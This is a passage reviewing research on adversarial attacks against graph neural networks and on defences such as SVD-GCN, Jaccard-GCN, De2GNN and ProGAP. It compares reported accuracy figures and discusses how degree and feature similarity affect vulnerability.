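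One study tested defences against attacks on single nodes and on whole graphs, before and after training, and summarised each defence by its accuracy over a range of attack budgets. For whole graphs, it counted only accuracy above that of a network that ignores the edges, since a defender could always use that network instead. Adaptive attacks lowered these summary scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

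SVD-GCN fared worst. Whole-graph attacks that changed only 2% of the edges pushed its accuracy below 24% on one of the citation networks. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this network Cora ML, but its 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges match the graph that Chen and colleagues call Cora. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about three days to get a first version of the SVD-GCN attack working, and about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

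Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences' settings to resist the new attacks, because many defences did poorly with their recommended settings. They also tuned the plain GCN. Both choices make the comparison fairer to the defences. However, a successful attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, unlike a certificate, and researchers have spent years on attacks against GCNs. The defended models may therefore be even weaker relative to the GCN than these results suggest.

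The study did not attack the median network or the original Soft Medoid. The most similar defence it tested was Soft-Median-GDC, whose partial success suggests that limiting outliers has some value. But it would be unsafe to assume that the plain median's gains hold to the same extent under an adaptive attack.

#### How the attacks use degree

The attacks on SVD-GCN connect nodes with very high degrees, as expected from the two-star example. Low-degree nodes are usually the better new neighbours on an undefended GCN, but they are of little use here because the approximation removes most of the weight of their edges. Edges to hubs survive the approximation, so the attacker uses them despite their lower aggregation weight. A defender therefore cannot watch a fixed list of dangerous neighbours, because the defence changes which ones are dangerous.

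The attacks on GNNGuard link nodes with very similar features and rely more on deleting edges. Deletions also matter more against Soft-Median-GDC. This is consistent with neither defence being able to restore a missing neighbour. Jaccard-GCN filters edges by shared words, but the edges that mislead it join nodes of different true classes as often as those that mislead a plain GCN. Sharing a word is evidently a poor test of whether two nodes share a topic.

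The target's degree also matters. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked nodes in six groups with between one and 25 neighbours, and set each budget as a percentage of the target's degree. They misled about the same share of targets in every group. One change per one-neighbour target was as effective as five changes per five-neighbour target. These results, averaged over defended and undefended models, show the same proportional relationship as the one-layer example. A relative budget hides the advantage of high-degree nodes, which is that the attacker has to change more edges.

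In attacks on the whole graph, the misclassified nodes came from all degree groups in roughly equal proportion, so the researchers couldn't confirm the common belief that such attacks mostly hit low-degree nodes. This is compatible with the finding that the partial graph attack gets stronger by selecting low-degree targets, because the nodes that existing attacks mislead aren't necessarily the best ones for an attacker to choose. The average over all models may also hide differences between them, for example if attacks on SVD-GCN mislead more hubs.

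### Low-degree nodes behind a defence

A defence can raise overall accuracy and still leave some nodes much worse off than others. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Metattack to add 25% more edges before training. On Cora and Citeseer, both Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN were then least accurate on nodes with few neighbours, and the gap between these nodes and the others was at least as large as in an unattacked GCN.

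Deleting edges can't fix the vulnerability of low-degree nodes, because they have little evidence to begin with. If a paper has one genuine citation and one fake one, removing the fake leaves it with a single neighbour, and mistakenly removing the genuine one too leaves it with none. Fang and colleagues' remedy, De2GNN, adds neighbours as well as deleting edges.

1. It deletes edges between nodes whose features are less similar than a threshold.
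2. It trains a GNN on the cleaned graph. If this model is confident about a node with five or fewer neighbours, De2GNN links the node to the few nodes that the model most confidently places in the same class.
3. It builds a second graph from the features alone, linking every node to those most similar to it. Changes to edges can't affect this graph.
4. It trains one GCN on each graph and learns, for every node, how much weight to give to each of the two outputs.

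The table shows accuracy after the attack, for all test nodes and for those with at most five neighbours.

| | Cora, all | Cora, low degree | Citeseer, all | Citeseer, low degree | PubMed, all | PubMed, low degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.7% | 44.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 56.5% | 57.9% |
| Median | 58.7% | 58.2% | 58.4% | 56.6% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| SVD-GCN | 64.5% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
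| Jaccard-GCN | 72.3% | 71.4% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| De2GNN | 75.4% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 84.7% | 84.9% |

The median network did worse than the undefended GCN on PubMed, although Fang and colleagues write that it defends better than a GCN. Metattack can concentrate many edges on the same nodes, and a median fails when half of its inputs are bad. However, the result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost eight points.

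The differences between all nodes and low-degree nodes look small because most nodes have a low degree and dominate both columns. On Cora, De2GNN beats Jaccard-GCN by 3.6 points on low-degree nodes. If a fifth of the test nodes have more than five neighbours, which is only a guess, its lead on those nodes is about one point, and it would narrow the gap between the two groups. On Citeseer, De2GNN gains 1.5 points in both columns, so it improves accuracy but does little to reduce the inequality. On PubMed, SVD-GCN is already slightly more accurate on low-degree nodes than overall. Among nodes with one to five neighbours, De2GNN is the most accurate method at every degree except degree five on PubMed, and its accuracy varies less with degree than that of the other methods.

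Fang and colleagues also removed each part of De2GNN in turn. Without the similarity filter, accuracy on low-degree nodes fell by 12.3 points on Cora, 9.4 on Citeseer and 11.7 on PubMed. Without the added neighbours, it fell by 3.1, 1.6 and 2.2 points. Most of the protection therefore comes from the same kind of filter as in Jaccard-GCN, and the added neighbours, which are aimed at low-degree nodes, make a modest contribution. The comparison with other defences also favours De2GNN somewhat, because they searched for its best thresholds but ran the others with default settings.

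They did not test De2GNN against an adaptive attack, and its second step has an obvious weakness. Suppose an attacker links a paper with two neighbours to a misleading paper that shares enough words with it to pass the filter. If the first model then confidently assigns the target to the wrong class, De2GNN adds at least three more neighbours from that class, even though the attacker added only one edge.

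### Separate prompts for two kinds of vulnerable node

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, treat low degree and dissimilar neighbours as two separate weaknesses. Their method, ProGAP, first trains an edge detector on a large graph that they have attacked themselves, so they know which edges are fake. The detector scores an edge from the features and neighbourhoods of the two nodes it connects. The defender then applies the detector to a different graph without retraining it, and deletes the edges with low scores.

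A detector trained on a shopping network may make mistakes on a citation network. ProGAP therefore adds a learned vector, called a prompt, to the features of some nodes to change how the detector processes them. One prompt is for weakness in degree and another is for weakness in similarity, and a node can get both, one or neither. Training adjusts the prompts so that a classifier performs well on the cleaned graph.

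The rule for the degree prompt is less direct than its name suggests. ProGAP marks a node as low-degree if its degree is below

$$\mu-H\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees and $H$ is the average similarity of linked nodes. With $\mu=4$, $\sigma=5$ and $H=0.2$, nodes with one or two neighbours qualify. With $H=0.8$, the threshold is zero and no node does. ProGAP then gives the prompt to nodes whose edges lead mostly to marked nodes. A paper whose only citation is to a hub would not get the degree prompt, even though it is about as easy a target as the graph contains. The similarity prompt follows the same two steps, with a node's average similarity to its neighbours in place of its degree.

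The next table shows accuracy after attacks that changed 25% of the edges, with both prompts and with one of them removed.

| | Cora, GraD | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, GraD | Citeseer, Metattack | PubMed, GraD | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts | 76.9% | 77.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| No degree prompt | 75.1% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| No similarity prompt | 69.9% | 75.1% | 67.4% | 68.5% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

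The similarity prompt matters more in five of these six cases. Removing the degree prompt lowers the score by at most 2.9 points here, and by less than one point on Citeseer and PubMed, which is within the variation between runs. On Cora-ML the drop is 2.8 points under GraD and 4.9 under Metattack. These figures are for the whole test set, so they don't show whether the degree prompt helps the nodes it is named after.

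Xue and colleagues report a test with adaptive attacks. After an evasion attack on Cora, ProGAP classified 71.5% of the nodes correctly, against 63.2% for Soft-Median-GDC and 59.0% for a plain GCN. On Citeseer, the figures were 66.0%, 52.9% and 45.4%. The strength of this evidence depends on which model the attacks were fitted to. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker has full access to ProGAP's detector and prompts, but Xue and colleagues describe the attacks in the experiment as "targeting classical defenses". If they planned the attacks on older defences and transferred them to ProGAP, the test has the flaw that Mujkanovic and colleagues criticised. An attack fitted to ProGAP would search only among edges that the prompted detector scores as genuine.
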